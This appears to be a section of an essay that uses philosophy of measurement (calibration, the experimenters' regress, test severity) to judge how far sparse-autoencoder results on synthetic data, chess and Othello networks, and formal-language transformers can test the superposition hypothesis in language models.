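An instrument is independent of a claim if its reliability does not rest on that claim. Franklin proposes calibrating the mercury thermometer against a constant-volume gas thermometer, which measures temperature through the pressure of a gas. This protects against an error that can occur even in a test the theory could fail. If mercury expanded unevenly, an iron rod that expanded evenly would appear to expand unevenly on the mercury scale. Independence is a matter of degree, though, because the gas thermometer's bulb also expands a little, and careful users correct for that.

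A test can be impossible to fail even if its instrument is independent of the theory being tested. Franklin's example is E1A, a neutrino experiment at Fermilab. Its original design recorded only events that included a particle called a muon. Weak neutral currents, a type of interaction that many physicists then believed did not exist, produce no muon. The muon detector's reliability did not depend on whether neutral currents existed, but the experiment could not have revealed them as designed. The experimenters changed the design after theorists told them that a new theory predicted neutral currents, and E1A became one of the experiments that discovered them.

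Perovic (2017), in *Experimenter's regress argument, empiricism, and the calibration of the Large Hadron Collider*, argues that calibration and measurement at the collider are too closely interrelated to count as independent, but that this does not make them viciously circular. Ritson and Staley (2020), in *How uncertainty can save measurement from circularity and holism*, discuss particle physics measurements that depend on an assumption the result may itself bear on. They address this problem through the evaluation of measurement uncertainty. If physicists work out how much the result would change under other assumptions, others can see how much it depends on the ones they used.

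| | The result could go against the claim | The result could not go against the claim |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Instrument independent of the claim | Gas thermometer, warming an iron rod | E1A's original design, looking for neutral currents |
| Instrument relies on the claim | Mercury thermometer, warming cold water | Mercury thermometer, testing its own mercury |

An SAE assumes linearity and sparsity. It can still test those assumptions, but only through results that its settings don't determine, such as the reconstruction error at a given width and L0.

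### Measuring temperature without a standard

Calibrating a mercury thermometer against a gas thermometer assumes that someone has already validated the gas thermometer. Early experimenters had no validated thermometer. Chang, in *Inventing Temperature* (2004), calls their difficulty the problem of nomic measurement. Inferring temperature from the length of a liquid column requires a law connecting the two, which experimenters could not establish without already knowing the temperatures.

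This was a practical problem, because thermometers filled with different liquids gave different readings. Suppose that mercury, alcohol and water thermometers all read 0 in freezing water and 100 in boiling water, with evenly spaced marks in between. When the mercury thermometer reads 50, the alcohol thermometer reads 44 and the water thermometer reads 26. When mercury reads 25, water reads 5. If temperature is an objective property, at most one of the three scales can be right. One could let each liquid define its own standard, or pick the liquid that makes the laws of heat simplest, but neither choice would show that the chosen thermometer measures a real quantity correctly.

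In the 1840s, Henri Regnault tested thermometers in a way that needed very little theory. An object has only one temperature at a time, so if a type of thermometer is correct, all thermometers of that type must agree. At high temperatures, mercury thermometers made from different kinds of glass disagreed, while air thermometers agreed well even when Regnault varied the density of the air. The air thermometers could have failed this test, and it did not assume that air expands evenly. But the test could not show that they were right, because thermometers that agree can all be wrong in the same way. Agreement between separately trained SAEs has the same limitation.

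In Chang's broader account, scientists start with a standard they trust only provisionally, use it to build a better one, and then use the better one to correct the first. People first judged heat by touch, and the thermometers they came to trust on that basis later showed that touch can mislead. Isaac argues in *Epistemic Loops and Measurement Realism* that such a loop, which might be thought to produce only consistency, is compatible with limited but genuine knowledge of stable "fixed points" in the world.

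Most of these examples come from physics, which may make them a poor guide to a young field. In *Measurement under uncertainty*, Şerban (2025) observes that case studies from physics and high-precision metrology largely shaped the consensus that reliable measurement needs elaborate theory. Şerban re-examines that consensus using early research on electrical activity in living tissue. Interpretability researchers also have to measure things before they have a settled theory of them.

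### The experimenters' regress

Even if a result could contradict a theory, a researcher may blame the instrument. The sociologist Harry Collins argued in 1985 that this leads to a regress. A correct result is one that a good apparatus produces, and a good apparatus is one that produces correct results. When people disagree about what the correct result is, they have no formal criterion for deciding which apparatus works. In his view, scientists end the dispute by negotiation, in which careers and social interests also matter.

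His main example is the early search for gravitational waves. Around 1970, Joseph Weber claimed to have detected them, but six other experiments found nothing. The Stanford Encyclopedia entry, which Franklin co-wrote, argues that physicists had good reasons to reject Weber's claim. His critics exchanged data and analysis programs. They also sent pulses of known energy into their detectors and detected the pulses, whereas Weber's analysis method missed such pulses. When they applied Weber's method to their own data, they still found no sign of gravitational waves. Weber also had a programming error that created false coincidences between his two detectors, and he once reported coincidences between recordings made four hours apart.

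Collins objected that the pulses were a surrogate signal, and that a detector's response to a surrogate gives no independent reason to trust its response to gravitational waves. The objection has some force in this case, since nobody had yet detected a real gravitational wave for comparison. Franklin answers in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Notes to Experiment in Physics* that the case is not at all typical of physics experiments. But SAEs have a similar problem. Researchers can plant known features in artificial data and see whether an SAE finds them, but nobody has a verified list of a language model's features to compare the planted ones with.

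Boyd (2021), in *Epistemology of Experimental Physics*, discusses an older dispute. In the 1660s, Christiaan Huygens placed a tube of water in the chamber of an air pump and pumped out the air. Ordinary water fell in the tube, but water stayed up if he had first removed its dissolved air. Huygens came to treat water staying up as a sign of a good pump. Robert Boyle suspected that Huygens's pump leaked. Each man was judging the pump by the result in dispute, as Collins describes.

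But Boyle also asked for a pressure gauge, which could have measured how much air was left without anyone first deciding what the water should do. After seeing the effect in London, he complained that the experimenters had not used one. Michael Nauenberg repeated the experiments with modern equipment and, in a 2015 article, estimated that the early pumps left more than 15% of normal air pressure in the chamber. That is enough to hold up about 1.5 metres of water, so Boyle's suspicion about leftover air was reasonable.

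Boyd concludes that calibration need not be circular. It uses a signal other than the one the experiment is designed to detect, and it relies on procedures that scientists have already established. Those procedures rest on others, but the chain can end in tentative assumptions that scientists may have to revise after later results.

The physicist Giacomo Morpurgo had unusually solid earlier results to rely on when he adjusted his apparatus. He was looking for electric charges smaller than the electron's, and at first the apparatus gave a continuous range. After he moved its plates further apart, it gave only whole multiples of the electron's charge. The Stanford Encyclopedia entry defends the adjustment on the grounds that decades of experiments had already found whole multiples, so an apparatus that could not reproduce them was faulty. Without those experiments, one could suspect him of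 adjusting the apparatus until he liked the answer. A researcher who retrains an SAE until its latents look sensible has no such body of results to appeal to.

### How likely was the result anyway?

Some tests could count against a claim but almost never do. The philosopher Deborah Mayo addresses this problem with the idea of severity in *Error and the Growth of Experimental Knowledge* (1996). A claim passes a severe test if the data fit it and the test would very probably have produced a worse fit had the claim been false.

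A calculation with made-up numbers shows how much this matters. Suppose that a hypothesis $H$ starts with a probability of 0.50 and that the test is passed with probability 0.95 if $H$ is true. Let $q$ be the probability of a pass if $H$ is false. After a pass, Bayes' theorem gives

$$P(H \mid \text{pass}) = \frac{0.95 \times 0.50}{0.95 \times 0.50 + q \times 0.50} = \frac{0.95}{0.95+q}.$$

| Probability of a pass if $H$ is false ($q$) | Likelihood ratio of a pass ($0.95/q$) | Probability of $H$ after a pass | Probability of $H$ after a failure |
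| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0.90 | 1.06 | 0.51 | 0.33 |
| 0.50 | 1.9 | 0.66 | 0.09 |
| 0.10 | 9.5 | 0.90 | 0.05 |

At $q=0.90$, a pass is almost no evidence for the hypothesis, even though it had a 95% probability under the hypothesis. A failure is still some evidence against it. At $q=0.10$, a single pass raises the probability of the hypothesis from 0.50 to 0.90.

Repeating a weak test doesn't help much. It would take about 42 passes at $q=0.90$ to provide as much evidence as one pass at $q=0.10$, and only if the passes were independent once we know whether $H$ is true. SAE results often won't be independent in this way. If an SAE passes on one model because of how SAEs work, it will probably pass on the next model for the same reason. A long list of successful SAE papers may therefore contain little more evidence than the first paper.

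Mayo would object to the starting probability of 0.50. She does not think testing a hypothesis requires assigning it a probability, and she treats severity as a property of the test and the data. But both approaches need an estimate of how often the hypothesis would pass the test if it were false.

For superposition, $q$ is hard to estimate because the hypothesis can be false in many ways. The features might be dense, lie along curves, or fit into perpendicular directions. Each alternative has its own $q$. A researcher can estimate one of these values by running the same SAE procedure on data or a network where the claim is known to be false and counting how often it passes, much as a permutation test uses shuffled data. A low pass rate on random activations is evidence that the procedure doesn't pass on everything, but it is little evidence about how often the procedure would pass on features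 that lie along curves.

The value of $q$ also depends on what researchers do with unwelcome results, because discarding failures raises the chance of a pass whether or not the hypothesis is true. Boyd describes how Robert Millikan left some oil drops out of his 1913 measurement of the electron's charge. Millikan marked one drop for publication as a fine example of his two methods of calculation, but when its charge came out about 40% too low, he wrote "Won't work" and left it out. He also seems to have omitted five others because they disagreed with the value he expected. With those five included, the largest departure from the mean would have been 2% instead of 0.5%. Franklin's reanalysis suggests that the omissions barely changed Millikan's final value, but Boyd argues that this doesn't excuse them, because Millikan had no way to know that beforehand.

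A researcher can also accept the failed result but blame some assumption other than the hypothesis, which philosophers call the Duhem–Quine problem. A severe test does not remove this problem, but the problem is smaller if other experiments have already tested that assumption.

### Theory-ladenness in interpretability

Several recent papers apply these ideas to interpretability. In *A Mathematical Philosophy of Explanations in Mechanistic Interpretability*, Ayonrinde and Jaburi (2025) use SAEs as their main example of theory-laden explanation. SAE training assumes sparsity and linearity, though it may seem free of theory because it needs no labels. Choosing a TopK or JumpReLU encoder adds the assumption that a feature's activation is not typically both small and important, a conjecture they call the Monotonic Importance Heuristic.

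Ayonrinde and Jaburi argue that some commitments of this kind are unavoidable. They give two reasons for choosing one: it may be a good guess about the data, or it may lead to explanations that people find easier to understand. The difference matters in a test of superposition because only the first reason is about the network.

They also say that an explanation must be falsifiable to count as mechanistic interpretability, and they set three conditions for saying that an activation pattern represents a property. The pattern must carry information about the property, the model must use that information, and it must be possible to edit the activation so that the model treats an input without the property as if it had it. An SAE's design does not ensure that its latents meet the last two conditions, so both can provide real tests of a latent's functional role. Neither tests overcompleteness,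 because a network could use all its features without having more features than dimensions.

Williams, Oldenburg and colleagues (2025), in *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs Philosophy*, question whether a network has one true decomposition. Wider dictionaries split features more finely, and they point out that this is a problem, as researchers often treat it, only if there is a single correct set of features. Biologists study ecosystems, organisms and cells without asking which level is the real one, and networks may likewise have several useful decompositions. They propose judging decompositions by how well they support causal understanding, prediction and intervention.

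This is a reasonable way to choose a tool, but it makes the superposition hypothesis harder to test. If several equally good decompositions have different numbers of features, the claim that a network has more features than dimensions needs a further rule about which features to count. Without that rule, it is hard to say what result would be evidence against the claim. Claims about whether the network uses a particular direction are less affected, because an experimenter can intervene on that direction without first deciding how many others there are.

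Williams and colleagues also warn that people use "feature" both for a direction inside a model and for the property it represents. The distinction matters when reading evidence because auto-interpretability scores concern the property and overcompleteness concerns the directions.

*Mechanistic Interpretability Needs a Logic of Inference* (Hu, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) bases five principles on a "Principle 0", which is that any inference about a mechanism depends on how researchers measured it. For example, activation patching results can change with how the experimenter corrupts the input and measures success. The next principle is to treat the object of explanation, whether a neuron, a feature or a circuit, as a hypothesis. For SAEs, this means that researchers who find a promising set of latents should also look for evidence at other levels.

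Hu and colleagues also explain why interventions, which are some of the best tests available, need careful interpretation. Briefly silencing one brain region in zebra finches disrupted the birds' song at once, but the song recovered after permanent damage to the same region. The silencing had disturbed other circuits downstream, so its effect was not a clean measure of what the region did. Language models can have the opposite problem, because when researchers remove an attention head, a component that moves information between positions in the text, later components can partly compensate, by an amount that varies with the input. The effect of ablating a latent may therefore be larger or smaller than the latent's own contribution to the computation.

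## Synthetic data that satisfy the hypothesis

Researchers who make artificial activations know the true features, which they don't know for language models. If they build the activations as sparse sums of known directions, the superposition hypothesis is true of those activations by construction, and they can check whether an SAE finds the directions. Sharkey, Braun and Millidge tested SAEs this way in 2022, in *Taking features out of superposition with sparse autoencoders*. *SynthSAEBench* (Chanin and Garriga-Alonso, 2026) cites dictionary learning research from 2010 that used the same basic method.

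### Planting features and looking for them

The procedure has five steps.

1. Choose $M$ directions $f_j$ in a space of $d$ dimensions, usually at random, with $M$ larger than $d$.
2. For each sample, decide at random which few features are present, and draw a strength $a_j$ for each of them. All the other strengths are zero.
3. Add up the result, $x = \sum_j a_j f_j$.
4. Train an SAE on many such $x$, without giving it the directions or the strengths.
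5. Compare the SAE's atoms with the true directions.

The last step needs a match score. The simplest one finds, for each true direction, the atom closest to it in angle:

$$r_j = \max_i \frac{f_j \cdot v_i}{\lVert f_j\rVert\,\lVert v_i\rVert}.$$

Korznikov and colleagues take this maximum cosine similarity from the 2022 report and count the features that score above 0.8. The threshold is fairly lenient, since an atom with a cosine of 0.8 is 37 degrees from the feature. Chance matches are not a concern, though, because with 3,200 random atoms in 100 dimensions, the best match for a given feature has a cosine of only about 0.35.

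A weakness of this score is that one atom can count for several features. If two true directions have a cosine of 0.9, an atom halfway between them has a cosine of 0.97 with each, so both features count as recovered. One-to-one matching prevents this by pairing atoms with features so that no atom or feature appears twice and the total similarity is as high as possible. The average absolute cosine over the pairs is called the mean correlation coefficient (MCC), although it averages cosines rather than correlations.

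Both scores concern directions only. To check whether a latent is active at the right times, Chanin and Garriga-Alonso pair it with the feature most similar to its atom and compute

$$F_1 = \frac{2PR}{P+R}.$$

Precision $P$ is the share of the latent's activations on which the feature is present, and recall $R$ is the share of the feature's occurrences on which the latent is active. These scores can disagree with MCC. The dictionary with three atoms for two features has a perfect MCC because two of its atoms lie exactly along the features, but the latents for those two atoms are inactive when both features are present, so their recall is only $1-p$.

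### 3,200 features in 100 dimensions

Korznikov and colleagues thought that earlier synthetic tests were too easy, because those tests typically had only about twice as many features as dimensions. They drew 3,200 random feature directions in 100 dimensions. On average, 20 features were active at once, each with a random strength that was typically around 1. They gave the SAEs 3,200 latents and a target L0 of 20, matching the true number of features and the average number active at once, neither of which anyone can determine for a language model.

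In one version, every feature was present in 1 sample out of 160. In the other, the frequencies had a long tail, from about 1 in 16 down to about 1 in 300,000. The team compared four types of SAE. One, the Matryoshka SAE, trains nested parts of the dictionary so that the first few latents must reconstruct the activation without the rest.

| SAE type | Features recovered, equal frequencies | Features recovered, long-tailed frequencies |
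| --- | --- | --- |
| TopK | 99.9% | 43% |
| BatchTopK | 3 of 3,200 | 7–9% |
| JumpReLU, Matryoshka | almost none | 7–9% |

With equal frequencies, the three unsuccessful types still had an explained variance of about 0.67. With long-tailed frequencies, all four types reached about 0.71. A researcher who saw only these values would have had no reason to suspect that a dictionary contained almost none of the true features.

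TopK's success with equal frequencies shows that the samples contained enough information to find nearly every direction, even with an ordinary one-layer encoder, so an impossible task does not explain why the other three types failed. Korznikov and colleagues suggest that TopK's strict limit leaves less room for alternative solutions. This may be right, but they did not test it. The explanation can't be that TopK's rule describes the data better, because the number of active features varied across samples, with a standard deviation of about 4.5, while TopK always uses 20.

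The 43% recovery rate understates how well TopK did on the features that matter most to the loss. Recovery counts every feature equally, but the loss depends mostly on the frequent ones. With this distribution, the most frequent 9% of features account for about 59% of all feature occurrences, and the most frequent 43% account for about 99%. The features that the SAEs recovered were almost all frequent ones, so TopK found nearly all the features that had much effect on the loss. If a language model also has many rare features, an SAE may miss most of its features while losing very little reconstruction quality. That would make SAEs unreliable for counting features.

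I'm less convinced that a more realistic test would only be harder. Korznikov and colleagues point out that their features were independent, whereas real ones are probably correlated, which does make recovery harder. But their space was also unusually crowded. If an encoder measures each feature by taking the dot product of $x$ with the feature's true direction, overlap with the other active features adds noise with a standard deviation of roughly 0.5 to a signal of about 1. Since about 3,180 features are absent from a typical sample, dozens of them will look as strong as a typical feature that is present.

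The size of this noise depends on the number of active features per dimension, which was 0.2 here. In the same team's experiments on the language model Gemma-2-2B, the SAEs had 80 to 320 active latents in 2,304 dimensions, or 0.03 to 0.14 per dimension. The number of active latents is a setting of the SAE, so it may not equal the number of active features. If the two are close, this noise is a smaller problem in the language model than in the synthetic data.

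Theory also suggests that 100 dimensions is tight. Shi and colleagues review results on how many dimensions a decoder needs to read back $k$ active features. A single linear map needs a number that grows almost as fast as $k^2$. Sparse optimization, which searches for a good code separately for each input, needs only about $k$ times a logarithmic factor. For $k=20$, ignoring constants, that is about 400 dimensions for the linear map and 100 for sparse optimization. An SAE's encoder is a linear map followed by a simple nonlinear step, so it has much less freedom than sparse optimization.

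### Errors that reconstruction does not reveal

An SAE can also have exactly the right atoms and still report the wrong strengths. Cui, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *On the Limits of Sparse Autoencoders*, analysed this case for an SAE that uses one matrix for encoding and decoding and has no bias and no L1 penalty. Let $F$ be the matrix whose columns are the true directions, so that $x = Fa$. If the atoms are the same directions and the code is $c$, the reconstruction is $Fc$ and its error is

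$$\lVert x-\hat{x}\rVert^2 = \lVert F(a-c)\rVert^2 .$$

We want $\lVert a-c\rVert^2$, the error in the strengths themselves, to be small. It can differ greatly from the reconstruction error, because any error that $F$ maps to zero has no effect on the reconstruction. With 3,200 features in 100 dimensions, such errors form a space of at least 3,100 dimensions. Only the limits on the code, such as sparsity and non-negativity, can exclude them.

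One of Cui and colleagues' examples has three features in two dimensions. The first feature has a dimension to itself, and the other two point in opposite directions along the second dimension. If the true strengths are $(0.5, 1.0, 0.8)$, the last two mostly cancel and the activation is $(0.5, 0.2)$. The SAE's code is $(0.5, 0.2, 0)$. The reconstruction is perfect, but the second feature, which is the strongest, looks weaker than the first, and the third looks absent.

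Strengths of $(0.5, 0.2, 0)$ would have produced exactly the same activation, so no other decoder could have done reliably better from the activation alone. The information was lost when the features were added together. I therefore think this particular failure is due to superposition itself, and the same ambiguity would arise in the later layers of a network that stored its features this way.

Cui and colleagues prove that the problem disappears in the limit of extreme sparsity, as the probability that a feature is active goes to zero, provided that no two directions are less than 90 degrees apart. The true directions then minimise the SAE's loss, and the code equals the true strengths. If the SAE also has as many latents as there are features, this solution is unique apart from the order of the latents. This holds because almost every input with an active feature has only one, so no other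 feature can cancel it.

This condition is hard to meet when there are many features. For at least 95% of samples to contain no more than one of 3,200 independent features, each feature would have to be present in only about 1 sample in 9,000. In Korznikov and colleagues' equal-frequency data, each feature was present in 1 sample in 160.

The condition on angles is even more restrictive. A space of $d$ dimensions has room for at most $2d$ directions that are all at least 90 degrees apart, so the guarantee covers at most 200 features in 100 dimensions. It doesn't cover the heavy overcompleteness that people usually associate with superposition in language models. The theory also doesn't explain why BatchTopK missed nearly every direction, because Cui and colleagues address wrong strengths, and in their example the maximum cosine similarity is 1 for all three features.

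### Correlated and nested features

Chanin and Garriga-Alonso wanted synthetic data that look more like what a language model might contain. Their standard benchmark has 16,384 features in 768 dimensions, and an average of 34 features are active at once. They estimate that the feature directions overlap about as much as a billion features would in a model the size of Gemma-2-2B.

To make features occur together, they draw correlated Gaussian numbers $g_i$, one per feature. Feature $i$ is present if $g_i$ exceeds a threshold chosen to give the desired probability $p_i$. They then arrange 10,880 of the features into 128 trees. A child feature such as "golden retriever" can be present only if its parent "dog" is present, and at most one child of the same parent can be present at a time. A child's strength increases with its parent's.

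They trained five types of SAE, each with 4,096 latents. This is a quarter of the number of features, so no SAE could have a latent for each feature. They justify the choice by saying that SAEs for language models always have fewer latents than the unknown number of true features. That is reasonable if the aim is to improve SAEs for a world in which the hypothesis holds, but the benchmark then assumes overcompleteness both in the data and in the width of the dictionary.

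None of the SAEs came close to perfect recovery. Matryoshka SAEs had the best MCC and the best F1, which peaked at about 0.88, even though they reconstructed the activations poorly. Classifiers trained on the true labels reached an average F1 of 0.97 for the 4,096 most frequent features, so a linear readout of those features was available that the SAEs did not learn.

The encoder of a matching-pursuit SAE picks the latent that best fits the activation, subtracts that latent's contribution, and does the same with what is left, for $k$ steps in total. These SAEs had the highest explained variance of all five types but poor MCC and F1.

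Chanin and Garriga-Alonso then kept the same features and varied the number of dimensions from 256 to 1,536, with L0 fixed at 25. Fewer dimensions mean more overlap between features. More overlap lowered the explained variance for the other types but raised it for matching pursuit, even as matching pursuit's MCC and F1 fell. They conclude that matching pursuit exploits the overlap to fit the activations without learning the features.

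A rough calculation suggests how this can happen. If matching pursuit selects 25 of 4,096 random atoms to fit a random vector, they capture less than a fifth of its squared length in 1,536 dimensions, but more than half in 256. In a small space, some atom always points roughly towards the part of the vector not yet fitted. An ordinary encoder can't exploit this as easily because it selects all its latents in one step, without accounting for what the others already explain.

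These results cast serious doubt on tests that use reconstruction, because the SAE with the best reconstruction is among the worst at finding the features, even though the hypothesis is true in these data. Stronger correlations between features had a similar but milder effect. Explained variance rose for most types of SAE, while F1 fell slightly.

### Checking the benchmarks against the truth

Most researchers evaluate SAEs on both reconstruction and SAEBench, the standard suite of tests for SAEs trained on language models. *Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?* (Chanin, 2026) checked whether SAEs that do well on three of the SAEBench tests also recover more of the true features. Chanin trained 35 SAEs on the data just described and built synthetic versions of the three tests.

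The first is sparse probing. The second, targeted probe perturbation (TPP), starts from several classifiers for related classes, removes the latents that matter most to one classifier, and measures how much more this damages that classifier than the others. The third, spurious correlation removal (SCR), starts from a classifier that has learned a misleading cue, such as gender when the task is to identify a profession, removes the latents most associated with the cue, and measures how much of the bias disappears.

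Chanin ranked the SAEs by each test and compared each ranking with the ranking by MCC. A rank correlation of 1 means the two rankings are the same, and −1 means one is the reverse of the other.

| Test | Latents used or removed | Rank correlation with MCC |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Sparse probing, single features | 1 | +0.70 |
| Sparse probing, single features | 16 | +0.49 |
| TPP | 10 | −0.03 |
| TPP | 500 | +0.60 |
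| SCR | 10 | +0.65 |
| SCR | 500 | −0.64 |

Sparse probing does reasonably well, but it can't distinguish good SAEs from very good ones. With 16 latents, almost every trained SAE had an accuracy above 0.99 on single features, although their MCC ranged from 0.56 to 0.79. TPP is uninformative at its usual setting of 10 latents.

Chanin included an artificial SAE with perfect atoms and perfect codes for the 4,096 most frequent features. At the usual setting of 10 latents, it scored lower on SCR than 11 of the 35 trained SAEs. This is probably because a perfect dictionary keeps the misleading cue in one or two latents, so removing ten also removes several unrelated features. Removing 500 would remove many more unrelated features, which would fit the negative correlation.

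SCR's usefulness may also depend on details of the generator. When Chanin changed how often features occur or how much their strengths vary, the correlation between SCR and MCC ranged from +0.90 to −0.10. Each figure comes from only five trained SAEs, so I wouldn't put much weight on the exact values. Still, nobody knows which settings are closest to a language model, so good agreement under one set is limited reassurance.

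We can't check auto-interpretability scores, which many people find the most persuasive, on synthetic data because synthetic features have no meaning to describe in words. Chanin ran a control on a Gemma Scope SAE instead. He shuffled its atoms among the latents, so that each latent was active on the same texts as before but had another latent's direction. The auto-interpretability score stayed at 0.790, and sparse probing accuracy went from 0.858 to 0.857. The score on RAVEL, a test that uses latents to edit facts in the model's output, fell from 0.697 to 0.290.

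The result follows from how the scores work, since the first two never use the decoder. But a score that stays the same when every latent has the wrong direction can't be direct evidence for linearity or overcompleteness.

### What synthetic success and failure can establish

All of these experiments test SAEs on data that satisfy the hypothesis. They help to estimate how often an SAE would pass a test if the hypothesis were true, but not $q$, the probability that it would pass if the hypothesis were false.

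Experiments on synthetic data show that a dictionary can score well without recovering the true features. So high explained variance for a language model isn't enough to infer that the dictionary's atoms are the model's features, even granting that the model uses superposition.

If SAEs miss most features even when the hypothesis is true, their disappointing performance on a language model is only weak evidence against the hypothesis. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso go further and say that the bottleneck is in the SAEs and their training, "not in the representation hypothesis". That is correct for their synthetic data, but in a language model the SAE could be inadequate and the hypothesis also false.

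A more interesting argument starts from resemblance. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso list five patterns that researchers had already observed with language models and that also appear in their benchmark:

- Matryoshka SAEs isolate concepts well despite poor reconstruction.
- Matching-pursuit SAEs reconstruct well but isolate concepts poorly.
- Supervised classifiers detect concepts better than SAE latents do.
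- A higher L0 raises recall and lowers precision.
- JumpReLU and BatchTopK perform about equally well.

They use the list to argue that results on the benchmark carry over to language models. They don't claim that it confirms superposition, but a reader might be tempted to infer that if SAEs behave the same way on data built according to the hypothesis as they do on language models, perhaps language models are built that way too.

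The strength of this argument depends on whether the same patterns would appear if the hypothesis were false, and I expect most of them would. Matching pursuit chooses each atom to reduce the remaining error, so it should reconstruct many kinds of data well. A classifier trained to detect a concept will usually detect it better than a latent that wasn't trained to. Allowing more latents to be active will catch more true cases and cause more false alarms, as loosening almost any detector would. JumpReLU and BatchTopK both apply thresholds to the output of a linear encoder, so I would be surprised if they behaved very differently.

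The success of Matryoshka SAEs is more informative, but probably about hierarchy among concepts rather than superposition. Their nested dictionaries suit data in which specific concepts belong to general ones. In Korznikov and colleagues' data, which had no hierarchy, Matryoshka SAEs recovered no more features than BatchTopK SAEs did. The two experiments differ in many other ways, so the comparison is only suggestive evidence that language models represent nested concepts, which they could do with or without more features than dimensions.

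Some of the resemblance was also deliberate. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso chose the size of the benchmark so that SAE training would behave realistically, and they matched the typical length of its activations to that of activations in a layer of the language model Pythia-160M. These are sensible choices for a benchmark, but a resemblance the designers aimed for is weaker evidence than one they did not expect.

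The overall ranking of SAE types also stayed the same across changes in the correlations, the frequencies, the spread of strengths and the depth of the hierarchy. This stability makes the benchmark more useful for comparing SAEs, but it also means that the ranking can't be used to tell which of these settings, if any, resembles a language model.

Chanin and Garriga-Alonso themselves suggest a better test, which is to build generators based on rival hypotheses and compare how SAEs train on each with how they train on language models. One generator could store features along curved surfaces, for example. To test overcompleteness, the most useful generator would keep the hierarchy and the correlations but have only 768 features, all perpendicular to one another. If the five patterns also appeared there, they would not support the claim that language models have more features than dimensions.

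## Networks whose internal structure is known

To learn how often an SAE reports sparse linear features that are not there, researchers need cases in which the superposition hypothesis is, or may be, false. Small trained networks can provide such cases because training determines how they store information, and researchers can sometimes work out how they do so without an SAE.

"Known structure" can refer to the structure of a network's input or of its computation. If a network takes lists of chess moves as input, anyone can compute the board position from the moves, so the position is ground truth about the input. But the network may not use the position, or may store it in an unexpected form. If someone compiles a program into a network's weights, the program is ground truth about the network's computation.

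If an SAE trained on a chess network has a latent that matches nothing on the researchers' list of board properties, the latent may be an artefact, or it may represent something nobody thought to list. A list of input properties can therefore reveal features that the SAE missed, but counting false alarms requires either a full account of what the network represents or a network known to lack the listed properties.

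### Chess and Othello

Karvonen, Wright and colleagues (*Measuring Progress in Dictionary Learning for Language Model Interpretability*, 2024) studied two transformers with eight layers and 512 dimensions. One had learned to predict moves from 16 million human chess games, the other from 20 million randomly generated Othello games. The training data for both listed only the moves, not the board positions. For each game, the team trained more than 500 SAEs, with 4,096 or 8,192 latents, on activations from the sixth layer.

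They defined a yes-or-no property for each kind of piece on each square, which gives 768 properties for chess and 128 for Othello, and scored the SAEs in two ways. Coverage is the F1 score of the latent that best detects each property, averaged over all properties. Board reconstruction uses 1,000 games to find every latent that identifies a property with at least 95% precision. On another 1,000 games, it predicts that a property is present whenever any of the latents found for it is active, and compares the predicted board with the real one.

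| Method | Chess, coverage | Chess, reconstruction | Othello, coverage | Othello, reconstruction |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| SAE, random weights | 0.11 | 0.01 | 0.27 | 0.08 |
| SAE, trained weights | 0.48 | 0.85 | 0.52 | 0.95 |
| Linear probes | 0.98 | 0.98 | 0.99 | 0.99 |

The SAEs extracted far more about the board from the trained networks than from networks with random weights. So for piece positions, a network that has learned nothing has a low probability $q$ of producing a good reconstruction score. *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers* (2025) found no such contrast between trained and random language models in auto-interpretability scores.

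It isn't low for every property. Karvonen and colleagues also scored more strategic facts about the chess position.

| Property | Reconstruction, trained weights | Reconstruction, random weights |
| --- | --- | --- |
| The player is in check | 1.00 | 0.00 |
| An en passant capture is legal | 0.92 | 0.00 |
| Which squares the opponent threatens | 0.93 | 0.73 |
| The player may still castle | 0.98 | 0.75 |
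| The player still has a queen | 0.97 | 0.95 |

They attribute the high scores on random weights to correlations with the move number or with patterns in the text, such as the special notation for castling. A latent that detects nothing can also raise coverage. If a property holds in a share $b$ of positions, a latent that is always active has an F1 of $2b/(1+b)$, which is 0.52 at $b=0.35$. Coverage for whether the player can give check was 0.54 with trained weights and 0.52 with random ones, so such a latent could explain much of both scores.

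The piece positions also needed a correction. Early in a game, most pieces are on their starting squares, so the move number alone is enough to predict much of the board. An SAE on the first layer, where linear probes found very little board information, scored 0.52 on reconstruction when the team counted pieces on their starting squares and 0.01 when it did not. The main results exclude these pieces. Shi and colleagues found no equivalent correction in the language-model benchmarks they reviewed.

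None of this tests overcompleteness in Othello, because its 128 properties would fit into 512 dimensions along perpendicular directions. The SAEs with good scores still had at least 4,096 latents. In chess, there are more properties than dimensions, and linear probes read them with an average F1 of 0.98. This gives some evidence of overlapping directions, though from the probes rather than the SAEs. It does not prove that the directions overlap, because piece positions are correlated, so the network could store fewer underlying features and the probes could still read every property.

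The gap between coverage and reconstruction fits the earlier toy results on combinations. Many latents detected a configuration, such as a white pawn on e4 together with a white knight on f3. Such a latent is a reliable sign of each piece but misses most positions that contain only one of them, so coverage is low. Reconstruction can be higher because it pools many latents. Knowing the board state isn't enough to determine whether the network itself has features for these configurations.

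### Grammars and hidden states

In *Analyzing (In)Abilities of SAEs via Formal Languages* (2024), Menon, Krueger and colleagues trained small transformers on three artificial languages: matched brackets, arithmetic expressions and a fragment of English with ten words for each part of speech. More than 99% of the strings each network generated were valid. The networks had 128 dimensions and two blocks, and the SAEs took the output of the first block as input.

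In the arithmetic language, operators come before their operands, so a natural way to produce a valid string is to count the expressions still missing. The count starts at one, an operator with $n$ operands adds $n-1$, and a digit subtracts one. One latent was active when exactly one expression was missing, with a correlation of 0.972. In the English fragment, the correlation was 0.985 for an adjective latent and 0.999 for an adverb latent.

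Menon and colleagues then clamped latents, fixing one at a chosen value and letting the rest of the network run on the SAE's reconstruction. They gave the arithmetic network unfinished strings that needed four, one, two and eight more expressions. It produced exactly the number needed whether they clamped the counter latent at its largest value, at zero or at minus its largest value. Clamping the adjective latent also had essentially no visible effect on the English network's output.

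This failure is striking because the network almost certainly uses the information. It has to identify adjectives to predict that a noun comes next. The latent tracks whether a word is an adjective, but the network doesn't seem to depend on the latent's direction to read that information. Even a 0.999 correlation with ground truth about the input is therefore weak evidence for a latent's functional role. Menon and colleagues do cite latents in larger models that have effects, such as one that makes Arabic text more likely.

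The English latents are also poor evidence for sparsity. They came from dictionaries with 1,024 latents, of which up to 128 could be active, in a space of 128 dimensions. The example with two opposite atoms per axis showed that 256 latents with at most 128 active can exactly rebuild any 128-dimensional activations. The counter latent came from a stricter dictionary, with 256 latents and at most 16 active.

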